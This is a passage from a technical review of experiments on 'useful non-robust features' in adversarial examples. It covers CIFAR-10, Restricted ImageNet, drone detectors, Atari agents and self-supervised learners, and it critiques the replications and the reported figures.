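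On simple pictures, networks learned from perturbed noise, but mostly less than from perturbed pictures. Six-layer convolutional networks trained only on perturbed noise correctly classified 27.9% to 33.2% of handwritten digits, depending on how the attack limited the change, and 26.2% to 30.2% of the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. Training on perturbed original pictures, again with random labels, gave 92.9% accuracy on the digits and 54.8% on the clothing when the attack had an ℓ2 limit. Noise had the predicted advantage only for attacks that changed a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, Kumano and colleagues used a WideResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer, and its accuracy stayed at chance, between 9.7% and 10.2%.

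The WideResNet did not have this problem when the perturbations were on photographs. With an ℓ2 limit, it reached 77.1% accuracy with random labels and 42.8% with a fixed shift, and the second figure is close to the 43.7% that a ResNet-50 reached in 2019. When the attacks changed only a few pixels, it still reached 54.9% with random labels and 16.8% with the shift. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise differs too much from natural images for the network to extract features that carry over. A deep network's early layers have to learn edges and textures, and on noise they can learn these only from the perturbation.

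A deep network can sometimes learn CIFAR-10 from images that started as noise. The version of D_NR built that way gave 45.60% accuracy, though that procedure could change each image much more. Together, the two results suggest that a deep network can use a faint perturbation only when it is added to a natural image, at least on CIFAR-10. The single-layer theory can't account for this, because its learner has no early layers to train.

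### Transformers, mixers and kernels

No one appears to have published a replication that trains a vision transformer or an MLP-Mixer with labels on D_det or D_NR. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. An MLP-Mixer alternates between layers that work within each patch and layers that combine information across patches. Unlike all five of the 2019 architectures, neither slides small filters across the whole image, so they would be a much harder test of whether the patterns depend on the architecture.

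Attack transfer gives some reason to expect that transformers would learn something from the same images. Adversarial examples made with slightly robust convolutional networks can fool vision transformers even when the attack targets a particular class, so both kinds of network must respond to some of the same patterns. But attacks from slightly robust models also change robust features, and a transformer might respond only to those, which point to the wrong class on D_det.

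A proper test would need to compare the results with natural training, because transformers trained from scratch on 50,000 small images tend to do worse than convolutional networks anyway. It would also need a version of D_det made with a transformer. If transformers learned from each other's perturbations but not from a ResNet-50's, the patterns would be real but specific to a family of architectures, much as Waseda and colleagues found with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

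The gap also affects the comparison of learning paradigms. Masked autoencoders normally use a transformer as their encoder, so when one learns little from a convolutional network's non-robust features, the training objective or the architecture may be responsible. Separating these explanations would require training a transformer with labels on the same images.

Kernel methods differ even more from convolutional networks. They classify an image by its similarity to the training images, using a fixed similarity function. Kumano and colleagues note that Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) tried to separate robust from non-robust features with the neural tangent kernel, a similarity function that describes how a very wide network behaves during training. The one-hidden-layer result is closely related, since its decision rule is also a weighted sum of similarities to training images. It suggests that a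 kernel classifier could learn from perturbations made for another kernel classifier, but the theorem does not show whether it could learn from perturbations made for a ResNet-50.

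## Whether the result holds on other datasets, scales and tasks

Most of the scores for relabelled images come from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs, and their models did considerably better there than on CIFAR-10.

### The scores on larger photographs

ImageNet has 1,000 narrow classes, many of them dog breeds. For Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues merged 203 of these into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They did this because training a robust model on all of ImageNet was difficult and took a great deal of computation. D_rand and D_det need only an ordinary source model, so this difficulty didn't rule out building them with all 1,000 classes.

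| | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on natural images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy after training on D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy after training on D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| D_det accuracy divided by natural accuracy | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Classes | 10 | 9 |
| ℓ2 budget | 0.5 | 3 |
| Change per pixel value, if spread evenly | 0.0090 | 0.0077 |
| Random augmentation of training images | D_rand only | neither |

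Fewer or coarser classes are unlikely to explain the better scores. Having nine classes instead of ten raises the accuracy of random guessing only from 10% to 11%, and CIFAR-10's classes are coarse too, since its "dog" covers every breed. The accuracies after natural training are also nearly equal, so the task can't be much easier.

The budget of 3 is six times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, which looks like a better explanation. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, it changes each value slightly less than the CIFAR-10 budget does. Its effect on a feature depends on how the feature adds up the pixels. If a feature is a weighted sum of pixels that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, an attack with budget ε can shift it by ε/0.25 standard deviations, which is 2 for a budget of 0.5 and 12 for a budget of 3. A larger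 image has more pixels, so small changes can add up to a larger shift even if no single pixel changes more. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, so the factor of six is only illustrative.

ImageNet also has nearly 1,300 training images per class, so 203 classes give roughly 260,000 images, about five times as many as CIFAR-10. In Kumano and colleagues' theory of networks with one hidden layer, more images help the perturbations outweigh the visible content when the labels are random. That would favour the larger dataset, at least for D_rand.

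Ilyas and colleagues didn't vary any of these factors separately. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper asked how sensitive the result was to ε, the attack budget, but the paper lists only one value for each dataset. Shrinking the same photographs to 32 pixels, while keeping the nine classes and the number of images, would show how much of the improvement comes from image size.

The nine classes are also very unequal. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes, and Ilyas and colleagues don't mention balancing them. Without balancing, a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58% on the test images. But training on D_det doesn't encourage that prediction. If the classes are numbered in the order given above, the fixed rule relabels dogs as cats, so "cat" is the most common training label, and a network that always predicted "cat" would score 2.5%.

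The 64.4% therefore can't come from copying the label frequencies, but it could depend heavily on one class. A learner that recognised 90% of the dogs would need to get only 29% of the other images right to reach 64.4%. The accuracy on each of the nine classes would show whether useful non-robust features exist for crabs and turtles as well as dogs.

The Restricted ImageNet results make it less likely that augmentation caused the twenty-point gap between D_rand and D_det on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues used augmentation only for D_rand on CIFAR-10, but for neither dataset on Restricted ImageNet, where the gap was still 23.5 points. The learning rates differed, at 0.01 for D_rand and 0.05 for D_det, but leaked robust features are a more likely cause of the gap, since they help on D_rand and hurt on D_det. Goh measured this leak only on CIFAR-10, so its size on Restricted ImageNet is unknown.

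### Replications

The first independent checks appeared three months after the paper, in a discussion that the online journal Distill organised. Adversarial-example research is prone to failed replications, because the same researchers have to both attack and defend, and can easily use a weak attack by accident. But Engstrom and colleagues report that the respondents had no failed attempts, helped by the code, models and datasets released by Ilyas and colleagues. Goh reproduced both D_rand and D_det with an ℓ2 limit. Nakkiran reproduced D_det with an ℓ2 limit and with a limit on each pixel value, and said that the effect was easy to obtain and survived many variants and settings.

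Replications find the effect, but its size varies. Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 with only 10 steps of PGD, compared with 100 in the original, and the learners reached 33.2% and 23.7% accuracy, well above chance but well below the original 43.7%. Later versions of D_det made from CIFAR-10 gave 42.8% in Kumano and colleagues' experiment with a WideResNet and 33.4% in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

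Nakkiran's results also count against the idea that a larger budget improves accuracy. Both attacks allowed ℓ2 changes more than three times the original limit, and both gave lower accuracy. The network and the number of steps also changed, so the budget may not be the cause. But a strong attack could plausibly lower accuracy, because it exaggerates the faint patterns, and a network trained only on exaggerated patterns may not respond to them at their natural strength.

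The effect isn't specific to CIFAR-10, which both Distill replications used. Waseda and colleagues obtained better-than-chance learning on STL-10 in 2021, and Kumano and colleagues did so on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended the test to medical and biological images in 2026.

The number of classes has varied much less. CIFAR-10, STL-10, Fashion-MNIST and the handwritten digits all have ten, and Restricted ImageNet has nine. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods included Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200, but used feature-matched images instead of relabelled ones. CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, or the full ImageNet would be a more demanding test of D_det. In the full ImageNet, a perturbation towards one breed of terrier would have to contain something that distinguishes that breed from other terriers, whereas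 a perturbation towards "dog" in Restricted ImageNet can use anything that distinguishes dogs from insects and fish. The learner's accuracy would probably fall, but even a low score could be strong evidence, because chance is only 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

All of these experiments use images, and the design doesn't transfer equally well to other kinds of data. A sound recording is a list of numbers that can be changed slightly, so PGD works on it much as it does on an image, although the limit on the size of the change would have to reflect what people can hear. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because an attacker has to replace letters or words, and a reader may notice the replacement or it may change the meaning. A change to a malicious program must leave the program working. In a table of ages, incomes and blood pressures, it isn't obvious what an imperceptible change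 would be.

The 2019 definition depends on which changes the adversary may make, so these differences affect what a result would mean. Suppose an experimenter builds a version of D_det from film reviews by replacing a few words in each positive review and labelling it "negative". If the replacements include "dull", a learner could do well on ordinary reviews by using a word that any reader understands. The accuracy would resemble the image result, but it wouldn't show that the learner used patterns people can't see. A convincing text experiment would also need to check that readers still judge the altered reviews to be positive.

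### Training choices that affect a replication

Ilyas and colleagues chose the training settings for each dataset with a grid search, which tried all 24 combinations of four settings. These were the learning rate (three values), the batch size (two values), whether to lower the learning rate during training, and whether to use augmentation. The selected combination was different for each relabelled dataset.

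| Training set | Learning rate | Batch size | Rate lowered during training | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_rand, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 128 | yes | yes |
| D_det, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 128 | yes | no |
| D_rand, Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 256 | no | no |
| D_det, Restricted ImageNet | 0.05 | 256 | no | no |

The paper gives accuracies only for the best settings, so a reader can't tell how much worse the other 23 were. A replication that used the usual recipe for natural CIFAR-10 images, which includes augmentation, might get a noticeably lower score on D_det. Such a score would not show that the features were absent.

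The search could also make the published scores slightly too high. If the 24 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 4 points above the average. Picking the best setting couldn't raise a score from 10% to 43.7%, but it could explain part of a difference between two research groups' results. The test on CIFAR-10.1 further reduces this concern, because those images weren't in the original CIFAR-10 test set.

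Choosing the settings is unusually difficult for D_rand and D_det. Normally an experimenter sets aside some training images, called a validation set, and keeps the settings that work best on them. This fails here because the validation images have altered labels too, which also makes it hard to decide when to stop training. Suppose two learners are trained on the version of D_det in which cats are labelled "dog". One learns the faint dog patterns, and the other learns that ears and whiskers mean "dog". Both label an altered cat from the validation set "dog", as expected, but only the first labels a natural photograph of a dog correctly.

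The problem is milder for D_rand because its random labels are unrelated to ears and whiskers, so a learner with a high validation score must be using the perturbations. But it might be using quirks that the source model's perturbations share and natural photographs lack, and then its validation score would still be a poor guide to its accuracy on natural images.

One solution would be to set aside natural images with correct labels, use some of them to choose the settings and the stopping point, and test on the rest. This would give the learner a little information from the correct labels, but choosing one of 24 settings conveys less than five bits, far too little to teach a network ten classes. A replication should also report how many altered images fooled the source model. If the attack is too weak, most images will have a wrong label and little in them that matches it, and the learner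 will fail whether or not useful non-robust features exist.

### One-class classification

A detector, such as the drone detectors that Lau and colleagues trained in 2024, has a different task from a CIFAR-10 classifier. It has to recognise one kind of thing and reject everything else, including things that were not in its training data.

Lau and colleagues' training set contained 328 pictures of drones and 328 of birds, bald eagles and airliners. The test pictures added vultures, airships, cranes and jeeps from ImageNet, along with aeroplanes, birds and trucks from CIFAR-10. This complicates the 2019 definition, because a feature's usefulness depends on the distribution of images. Wings might help separate drones from birds but not from jeeps. Lau and colleagues therefore measured usefulness separately for each kind of picture.

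Each detector consisted of a frozen encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, and a small network trained on top of it to recognise drones. The encoders were MobileNetV3-small, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet-18. Each picture in the relabelled data was given a random label, "drone" or "not drone", and altered with PGD to make the detector predict that label. A second detector was then trained on these pictures and tested on both altered and natural test pictures.

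Detectors were scored by average precision, which is 1 when a detector ranks every drone above every other picture. A detector that ranks pictures at random scores about the share of the test set labelled as drones. That share was 0.256 for the drones and birds, and 0.5 for the altered pictures, because half of them were randomly labelled as drones.

The second detectors scored 0.998 with MobileNetV3 and 0.999 with ResNet-18 on images of drones and airliners whose pixel values had been changed by up to 0.25 of the full range. The EfficientNetB0 detector scored 0.484, about the same as guessing. Lau and colleagues take this to mean that the MobileNetV3 and ResNet-18 detectors had learned useful non-robust features and the EfficientNetB0 detector had not.

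The scores on natural pictures don't support that reading of the high scores. They show the problem with validation sets in an extreme form.

| Training data | EfficientNetB0, natural drones and birds | ResNet-18, natural drones and birds |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Altered by up to 0.5 per pixel value | 0.256 | 0.224 |
| Altered by up to 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.475 |
| Altered by up to 4/255 | 0.268 | 0.496 |

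With a limit of 0.5, the ResNet-18 detector was nearly perfect on altered pictures but learned nothing that helped with real drones. The frozen encoder probably explains this. If both detectors used the same encoder, the attack only had to move the encoder's output into a region that the first detector classified as "drone". The second detector could then learn where that region was, even if pictures of real drones produced outputs nowhere near it. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, the learner started from random weights and had to form its own features.

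The ResNet-18 detector did better with smaller perturbations. At 4/255, which people would hardly notice, it scored 0.496, about twice the chance level, though the three runs varied considerably. This weakens the case against useful non-robust features, but it isn't clean evidence for them because random labels allow robust features to leak. The EfficientNetB0 detector stayed close to chance at all perturbation sizes.

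The attack may also have been poorly suited to the smallest limit. Lau and colleagues took their step length of 0.1 from Ilyas and colleagues, who used it as the ℓ2 length of the whole step. If Lau and colleagues applied it to each pixel value instead, a single step was about six times the limit of 4/255, and PGD would jump between the two ends of the allowed range instead of gradually improving the perturbation. The detector's last layer may also have hindered the attack. Its output barely changes for values far from a fixed centre, so PGD may have had almost no gradient to follow.

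Lau and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its robustness predicts whether its non-robust features are useful. Three encoders can't establish this, since they differ in architecture as well as size. All three also learned their features by classifying ImageNet, and only the small network on top was trained on drones. The experiment therefore tests whether features from one supervised task can carry information about another.

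It also does not test learning without labels. *One-Class Classification*, a 2021 survey, describes the strict form of the task, which allows no examples from outside the class during training. Lau and colleagues trained their detectors on equal numbers of labeled drone and non-drone pictures. The detectors faced unfamiliar objects at test time, but they learned much as an ordinary two-class classifier does.

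### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and learns from rewards, without being told the correct action. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for non-robust features in agents that play Atari games by seeing the screen and picking joystick actions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes such a game mathematically by its states, actions, rewards and the rules for moving between states.

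Because there are no labels, Korkmaz measured the harm an attack does to the agent's total reward R. A direction v in the space of screen images is a high-sensitivity direction if, for some small ε,

$$\mathbb E_{a_t\sim\pi(s_t+\varepsilon v,\cdot)}[R]\;\ll\;\mathbb E_{a_t\sim\pi(s_t,\cdot)}[R],$$

while a random direction of the same length leaves the reward almost unchanged. Here s_t is the screen at time t, a_t is the action, and π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

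Korkmaz shows how such directions arise in a simple linear policy. Each action a has a vector of weights w_a, and the agent picks the action with the highest score ⟨w_a, s⟩. Suppose some action b is harmful in many states, the best action beats it by at most d, and the inner product of w_b with any other weight vector is below α‖w_b‖², where α is less than 1. Adding εw_b to the screen raises b's score by ε‖w_b‖² and any other score by less than εα‖w_b‖². The agent therefore chooses b whenever

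$$\varepsilon\,\|w_b\|>\frac{d}{(1-\alpha)\,\|w_b\|}.$$

With d = 1, α = 0.5 and weight vectors of length 10, a change of length 0.2 is enough. A random change of that length in 10,000 dimensions would typically alter each score by only 0.02. The argument holds for any weights that meet the conditions, whether or not they represent something useful about the game, so finding a high-sensitivity direction does not by itself show that the agent uses a useful feature.

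Korkmaz computed a perturbation for one randomly chosen screen and added it to every screen of another episode, either of the same game or of a different one. The perturbations were small enough that random noise of the same size did little damage. The two attack methods were C&W, which searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's action, and ENR, which also favours changes confined to fewer pixels. An impact of 0 means the agent scored as well as usual, and 1 means it did as badly as an agent that always picks the worst action.

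| Game | Random noise | ENR, same game | ENR, from another game | C&W, from another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.036 |
| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.017 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 |

A perturbation from another game did far more damage than noise in all six games when it was computed with ENR, but no more damage than noise in three of them when it was computed with C&W. How much sharing one finds between games therefore depends strongly on the method used. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later described the directions as similar across games and intrinsic to the training environment, without mentioning this dependence.

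Korkmaz's evidence that the directions are features comes from the agents' actions. In JamesBond, one fixed perturbation pushed many different choices towards the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The fixed perturbation had an impact of 0.612, compared with 0.098 when a new one was computed for every screen, because the errors then varied. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed choices went to a single action, and the agent got stuck. In TimePilot the figure was only 19%. Korkmaz argues that a consistent shift towards one action suggests a pattern that the agent uses to choose that action.

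Such a shift shows that the agent responds to the pattern, but not that the pattern normally indicates a good time to take the action. An agent with a useless quirk could shift just as consistently. Ilyas and colleagues could distinguish useful features from quirks because they trained a new model on perturbed inputs, but Korkmaz didn't train a new agent on perturbed screens.

The transfer between games is also hard to explain with the 2019 theory. That theory predicts shared features for models trained on separate samples of one distribution, but Pong and RoadRunner look quite different and require different play. The agents had similar networks and the same training algorithm, so their common weakness could come from those instead. Korkmaz favours the environments as the explanation, partly because the directions also affected adversarially trained agents. A perturbation from an ordinary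 CrazyClimber agent lowered the performance of such agents by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong. But they were also trained with a variant of the same basic algorithm, so the algorithm could still be the cause.

A closer equivalent of D_det would start with recorded games by a skilled agent. For each screen, the experimenter would replace the agent's action by a fixed rule, such as swapping left and right, and perturb the screen until the agent chose the replacement. A new network would learn to imitate the replacement actions from the altered screens, then play the original game. If it relied on the visible content, it would steer the wrong way and lose. If it scored better than an agent that acts at random, the perturbations must have contained patterns useful for playing the game.

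## Contrastive, masked and diffusion models trained on non-robust data

Korkmaz's experiments changed both the task and the learning method. Li and colleagues kept the original task, classifying natural photographs, and trained four models on feature-matched datasets like D_NR: a supervised network, a contrastive encoder (SimCLR), a masked autoencoder (MAE) and a diffusion model (DDPM).

### How Li and colleagues ran the experiment

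The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. Each dataset had a non-robust version, made with an ordinary supervised source model, and a robust version, made with an adversarially trained one. As in the 2019 experiments, a cat image altered to match a dog image's activations was labeled as a dog.

The robust and non-robust versions differ in their optimization settings as well as their source models. For the non-robust data, Li and colleagues took steps of length 0.1 and limited the total change to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. For the robust data, they took steps ten times as long and set no limit. Both versions used 1,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. The limit of 0.5 is tighter for Tiny-ImageNet because its images have four times as many pixel values. Spread evenly, a change of that size shifts each value by 0.0045,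 half as much as on CIFAR-10.

| Learner | Network | Passes through CIFAR-10 | Passes through Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 | 50 | 100 |
| Contrastive (SimCLR) | ResNet-18 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Masked (MAE) | vision transformer (tiny for CIFAR-10, base for Tiny-ImageNet) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Diffusion (DDPM) | U-Net | 1,000 | 1,500 |

A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it. Li and colleagues took the diffusion model's features from the fourth enlarging layer of its U-Net. Earlier work had found that features from this layer work about as well for classification as those from other self-supervised encoders.

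Short training is unlikely to explain the low self-supervised scores. With batches of 512 images, SimCLR's weights were updated about 196,000 times on CIFAR-10, ten times as many updates as the supervised network received. Unsuitable settings are a more plausible cause. Li and colleagues used common default values and saw no need to optimise them, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had tried 24 combinations of settings for their relabelled datasets.

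The linear probes trained on the same altered images as their encoders, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on Tiny-ImageNet. All tests used natural images.

### The scores

The table gives relative usefulness, so a score of 1 would mean that a method learned as well from the altered images as from natural ones.

| Dataset | Features | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
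| CIFAR-10 | non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |

The supervised score of 0.914 is close to the 2019 ratio of 0.92 (87.68% accuracy on D_NR against 95.3% on natural images). Ilyas and colleagues had stated no limit on the change to each image, so a limit of 0.5 seems to reduce a supervised learner's accuracy on CIFAR-10 very little. The supervised network did slightly better on the non-robust data than on the robust data, while all three self-supervised methods did far worse on the non-robust data.

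Their scores are poor but above chance. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would score about 0.11 for a method that reaches 95% accuracy on natural images. Li and colleagues report 78.51% on natural images for a contrastive classifier in another experiment, so guessing would score about 0.13. If the encoder in the main experiment matched that accuracy, its score of 0.433 means that it classified about 34% of natural images correctly after training on non-robust data. Subtracting the ten points for guessing from both accuracies lowers the contrastive score to about 0.35 and the supervised score only to about 0.90.

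The masked autoencoder's score of 0.307 is harder to convert to an accuracy, because Li and colleagues report only relative scores for the main experiment. The score would correspond to guessing only if the model's accuracy after training on natural images were 33% or lower. An encoder that weak would be a poor choice for comparing datasets.

Random guessing on Tiny-ImageNet gives 0.5% accuracy, so the contrastive score of 0.074 would match chance only if natural training had given 6.8%. If natural training gave 40%, the encoder trained on non-robust data reached about 3%, six times chance. The encoder clearly learned something, but so little that Li and colleagues are right to call such representations hardly usable.

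The supervised score also fell, from 0.914 on CIFAR-10 to 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the Tiny-ImageNet non-robust images were less useful for training even with the method that suited them best. The tighter per-pixel limit and the larger number of classes may have contributed. But the self-supervised scores fell further. The contrastive encoder's score was 47% of the supervised score on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Tiny-ImageNet.

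Of the three self-supervised models, the diffusion model scored highest on non-robust data from both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. This fits the theoretical prediction that diffusion training picks up small-magnitude features that classification training may neglect, although the supervised network still did much better. The masked autoencoder scored lowest on CIFAR-10, and the contrastive encoder scored lowest on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues report one value for each combination, with no spread over repeated runs, so a difference as small as that between 0.134 and 0.141 means little. The difference between 0.433 and 0.914 is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs.

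### Errors and gaps in the published results

Li and colleagues define the cross-paradigm score as the lowest of the four scores. Their CIFAR-10 values of 0.307 and 0.791 match this definition, but their Tiny-ImageNet values don't. The paper gives 0.134 for non-robust features, although the contrastive score in the same row is 0.074, and 0.672 for robust features, although the lowest score in that row is 0.691. The NeurIPS proceedings version and a May 2024 revision have the same numbers. Either some individual scores or the minima are wrong, but robust features score higher than non-robust features in both cases.

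Li and colleagues include another column of scores, which they attribute to the 2019 paper, to show that robust and non-robust features look alike when only supervised learning is considered. The score for robust CIFAR-10 data is 0.854, which matches the 2019 accuracy of 85.40% and is therefore not a ratio like the neighbouring scores. The score for non-robust data is 0.823, although Ilyas and colleagues reported 87.68%. The column also contains two values for Tiny-ImageNet, 0.407 and 0.396, but the 2019 experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The supervised scores in the main table are a better basis for the comparison.

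Which supervised network was used matters more for interpreting the result. According to the main text, it was a ResNet-50, but according to the appendix, the usefulness experiments used a ResNet-18 and the attack transfer experiments used a ResNet-50. The published code, PKU-ML's *AdvNotRealFeatures*, uses a ResNet-18 by default for both supervised and contrastive learning. If the appendix and code are right, the supervised and contrastive learners had the same architecture, so a change of network can't explain the drop from 0.914 to 0.433. If the supervised network was a ResNet-50, the network's size changed along with the objective. The masked autoencoder and the diffusion model differed in architecture from the supervised network either way.

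PKU-ML also provides the altered datasets, the model weights and a script that runs the whole evaluation, so anyone can check these points. The quickest useful addition would be to report the accuracies used to calculate the ratios.

### What the robust data control for

The high scores on robust data make it unlikely that the low scores on non-robust data come from a coding mistake or a general failure to cope with artificial images, since either would probably have lowered both sets of scores. Self-supervised training evidently works on images that an optimiser has altered, and a probe trained on such images can do well on natural ones.

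But the robust data differ from the non-robust data in more than the robustness of their features. With an adversarially trained source model and no limit on the change, optimisation can visibly turn an image of a cat into one of a dog. Both of SimCLR's crops then show something like a dog, which matches the label used to train the probe. In the non-robust data, the crops still show a cat, but the probe is trained to label it a dog. The robust images therefore favour any method that learns from what is most prominent in a picture, even apart from any effect of the features' fragility.

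A fairer control would use the adversarially trained source model with the same limit of 0.5. The pictures would look like cats and be labeled as dogs, but they would contain few non-robust dog patterns. If SimCLR scored around 0.13 on them, its higher score of 0.433 on the ordinary non-robust data would reflect a real gain from the non-robust patterns. If it scored around 0.4, most of the 0.433 would come from something else.

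Li and colleagues also attacked the encoders they had trained on robust CIFAR-10 data, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. These encoders kept between 79% and 90% of their natural accuracy on ordinary photographs but failed almost completely under attack.

| CIFAR-10 training data | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.22% | 2.33% | 3.41% | 0.00% |
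| Robust, from a supervised source | 0.23% | 2.73% | 2.54% | 3.52% |
| Robust, from a contrastive source | 1.28% | 1.16% | 1.19% | 2.21% |

The first of the robust datasets gave the self-supervised encoders almost no protection against attacks. The features that these encoders and their probes used to classify photographs were useful, but an attacker could easily reverse them. By the 2019 definition, self-supervised encoders with probes therefore compute useful, non-robust features, whether they train on natural photographs or on robust data. That definition is easy to satisfy, and some of the attacks may exploit bugs. Still, the low scores in the main experiment concern the particular features that a supervised source model put into the images, so they can't mean that self-supervised learners use only robust features.

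Training choices can also greatly affect the robustness results. For a supervised network trained on robust data from a source model hardened against ℓ2 attacks, Li and colleagues first reported 3.65% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, then 18.93% in their 2024 revision. They also added an experiment in which the same kind of network reached 8.24% without augmentation and 20.76% with random flips, crops and colour changes. Accuracy on natural images rose much less, from 77.82% to 82.51%. The usefulness scores did not change in the revision, and no similar experiment tests how much they depend on augmentation.

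### Perturbations made from self-supervised models

Supervised learners may have an advantage because the features came from a supervised network. If so, each self-supervised method should have the same advantage with features from its own kind of model. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by making non-robust data from the contrastive, masked and diffusion models.

They couldn't simply attack a class label, because these models don't use labels. For the contrastive model, they changed a picture until the encoder represented it like the target photograph and unlike the other photographs in the batch. (Taken literally, their printed formula does the reverse, probably because a minus sign is missing.) For the other two models, they looked for an altered picture x′ that minimises

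$$\text{masked: } \|f(\Gamma(x'))-x\|_2^2,\qquad \text{diffusion: } \|f(\Gamma(x'))-(x-x')\|_2^2 ,$$

where x is the target photograph, f gives the model's output, and Γ hides patches or adds noise. Suppose x is a dog and x′ starts as a cat. The masked autoencoder receives part of the altered cat and should reconstruct the dog. The diffusion model receives the altered cat with noise on it, and the "noise" it predicts should be the difference between the two pictures.

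The results are accuracies on natural test images, not ratios, so chance is 10% throughout.

| Source model | Start | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked learner | Diffusion learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | noise | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked | noise | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | noise | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |
| Contrastive | photographs | 22.18% | 41.80% | 14.33% | 11.91% |
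| Masked | photographs | 14.11% | 9.29% | 32.80% | 21.78% |
| Diffusion | photographs | 12.47% | 9.86% | 18.25% | 39.41% |

In every row, the learner of the same kind as the source model has the highest accuracy, as Li and colleagues expected from shortcuts. The difference is clearest when the source is contrastive and the starting point is noise, where a contrastive learner reached 60.02% and a supervised one 18.71%.

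The results for the masked source model are much less clear. When the images started as noise, a contrastive learner reached 21.65% accuracy and a masked learner 22.19%, a difference that could be due to chance with 10,000 test images. When the images started as photographs, the masked learner rose to 32.80% and the contrastive learner fell to 9.29%, no better than guessing. Whether the source model supplies patterns that both paradigms can use or only one can use appears to depend on the starting images.

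Some methods also share features. Li and colleagues describe supervised and contrastive learning as discriminative, because both learn to tell images apart, and masked and diffusion training as generative, because both learn to restore an image. In five of the six rows, the second-best learner belongs to the same group as the source. With photographs as the starting images, for example, a diffusion learner got 21.78% from the masked source, while the supervised learner got 14.11%. This pattern fits better with the intermediate view, that learners share more features the more their training has in common, than with the view that each paradigm's shortcuts are entirely its own.

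Comparing each learner's results down its column gives a different picture from comparing the learners along a row. In the main experiment, where a supervised network supplied the features, the diffusion learner's relative usefulness was 0.512. If its accuracy after natural training was above 77%, it classified more test images correctly than the 39.41% it managed with a diffusion model's patterns. That seems likely, because Li and colleagues chose its features for their good classification performance. The contrastive learner got an estimated 34% from supervised patterns, not far below the 41.80% it got from contrastive ones. The masked autoencoder's relative usefulness of 0.307 corresponds to at most 30.7% from supervised patterns, compared with 32.80% from masked-autoencoder ones.

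A self-supervised learner thus gains little or nothing when the source is its own kind of model rather than a supervised one. This weakens the claim that a mismatch of paradigms causes the low scores in the main experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because the datasets were made differently. For the supervised source, Li and colleagues matched the activations of an inner layer, which a learner could use for classification. For the masked and diffusion sources, they matched pixels in the model's output, which may contain little information about the class. Matching the encoder's activations for all four sources would make the rows comparable.

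A contrastive learner did much better when images from a contrastive source model began as noise (60.02%) than when they began as photographs (41.80%), whereas masked and diffusion learners did better with photographs, as supervised learners had in 2019. One explanation for the contrastive result is that noise contains no visible object to compete with the pattern that the source model added. But Li and colleagues list a limit of 0.5 for non-robust data made from noise and don't say whether it applied here. If it did, the training images would have remained almost pure noise. The 60.02% result would then be remarkable and worth replicating, because Kumano and colleagues' WideResNet learned nothing about CIFAR-10 from perturbed noise.

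A supervised network scored only 18.71% after training on images from which a contrastive learner reached 60.02%. A supervised network can use any pattern that correlates with the labels, but this one failed to extract the useful information in the same images in a form that worked on photographs. By the same reasoning, a self-supervised encoder's low score on data from a supervised source doesn't show that the data lack information about natural images.

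### An earlier test with a contrastive encoder

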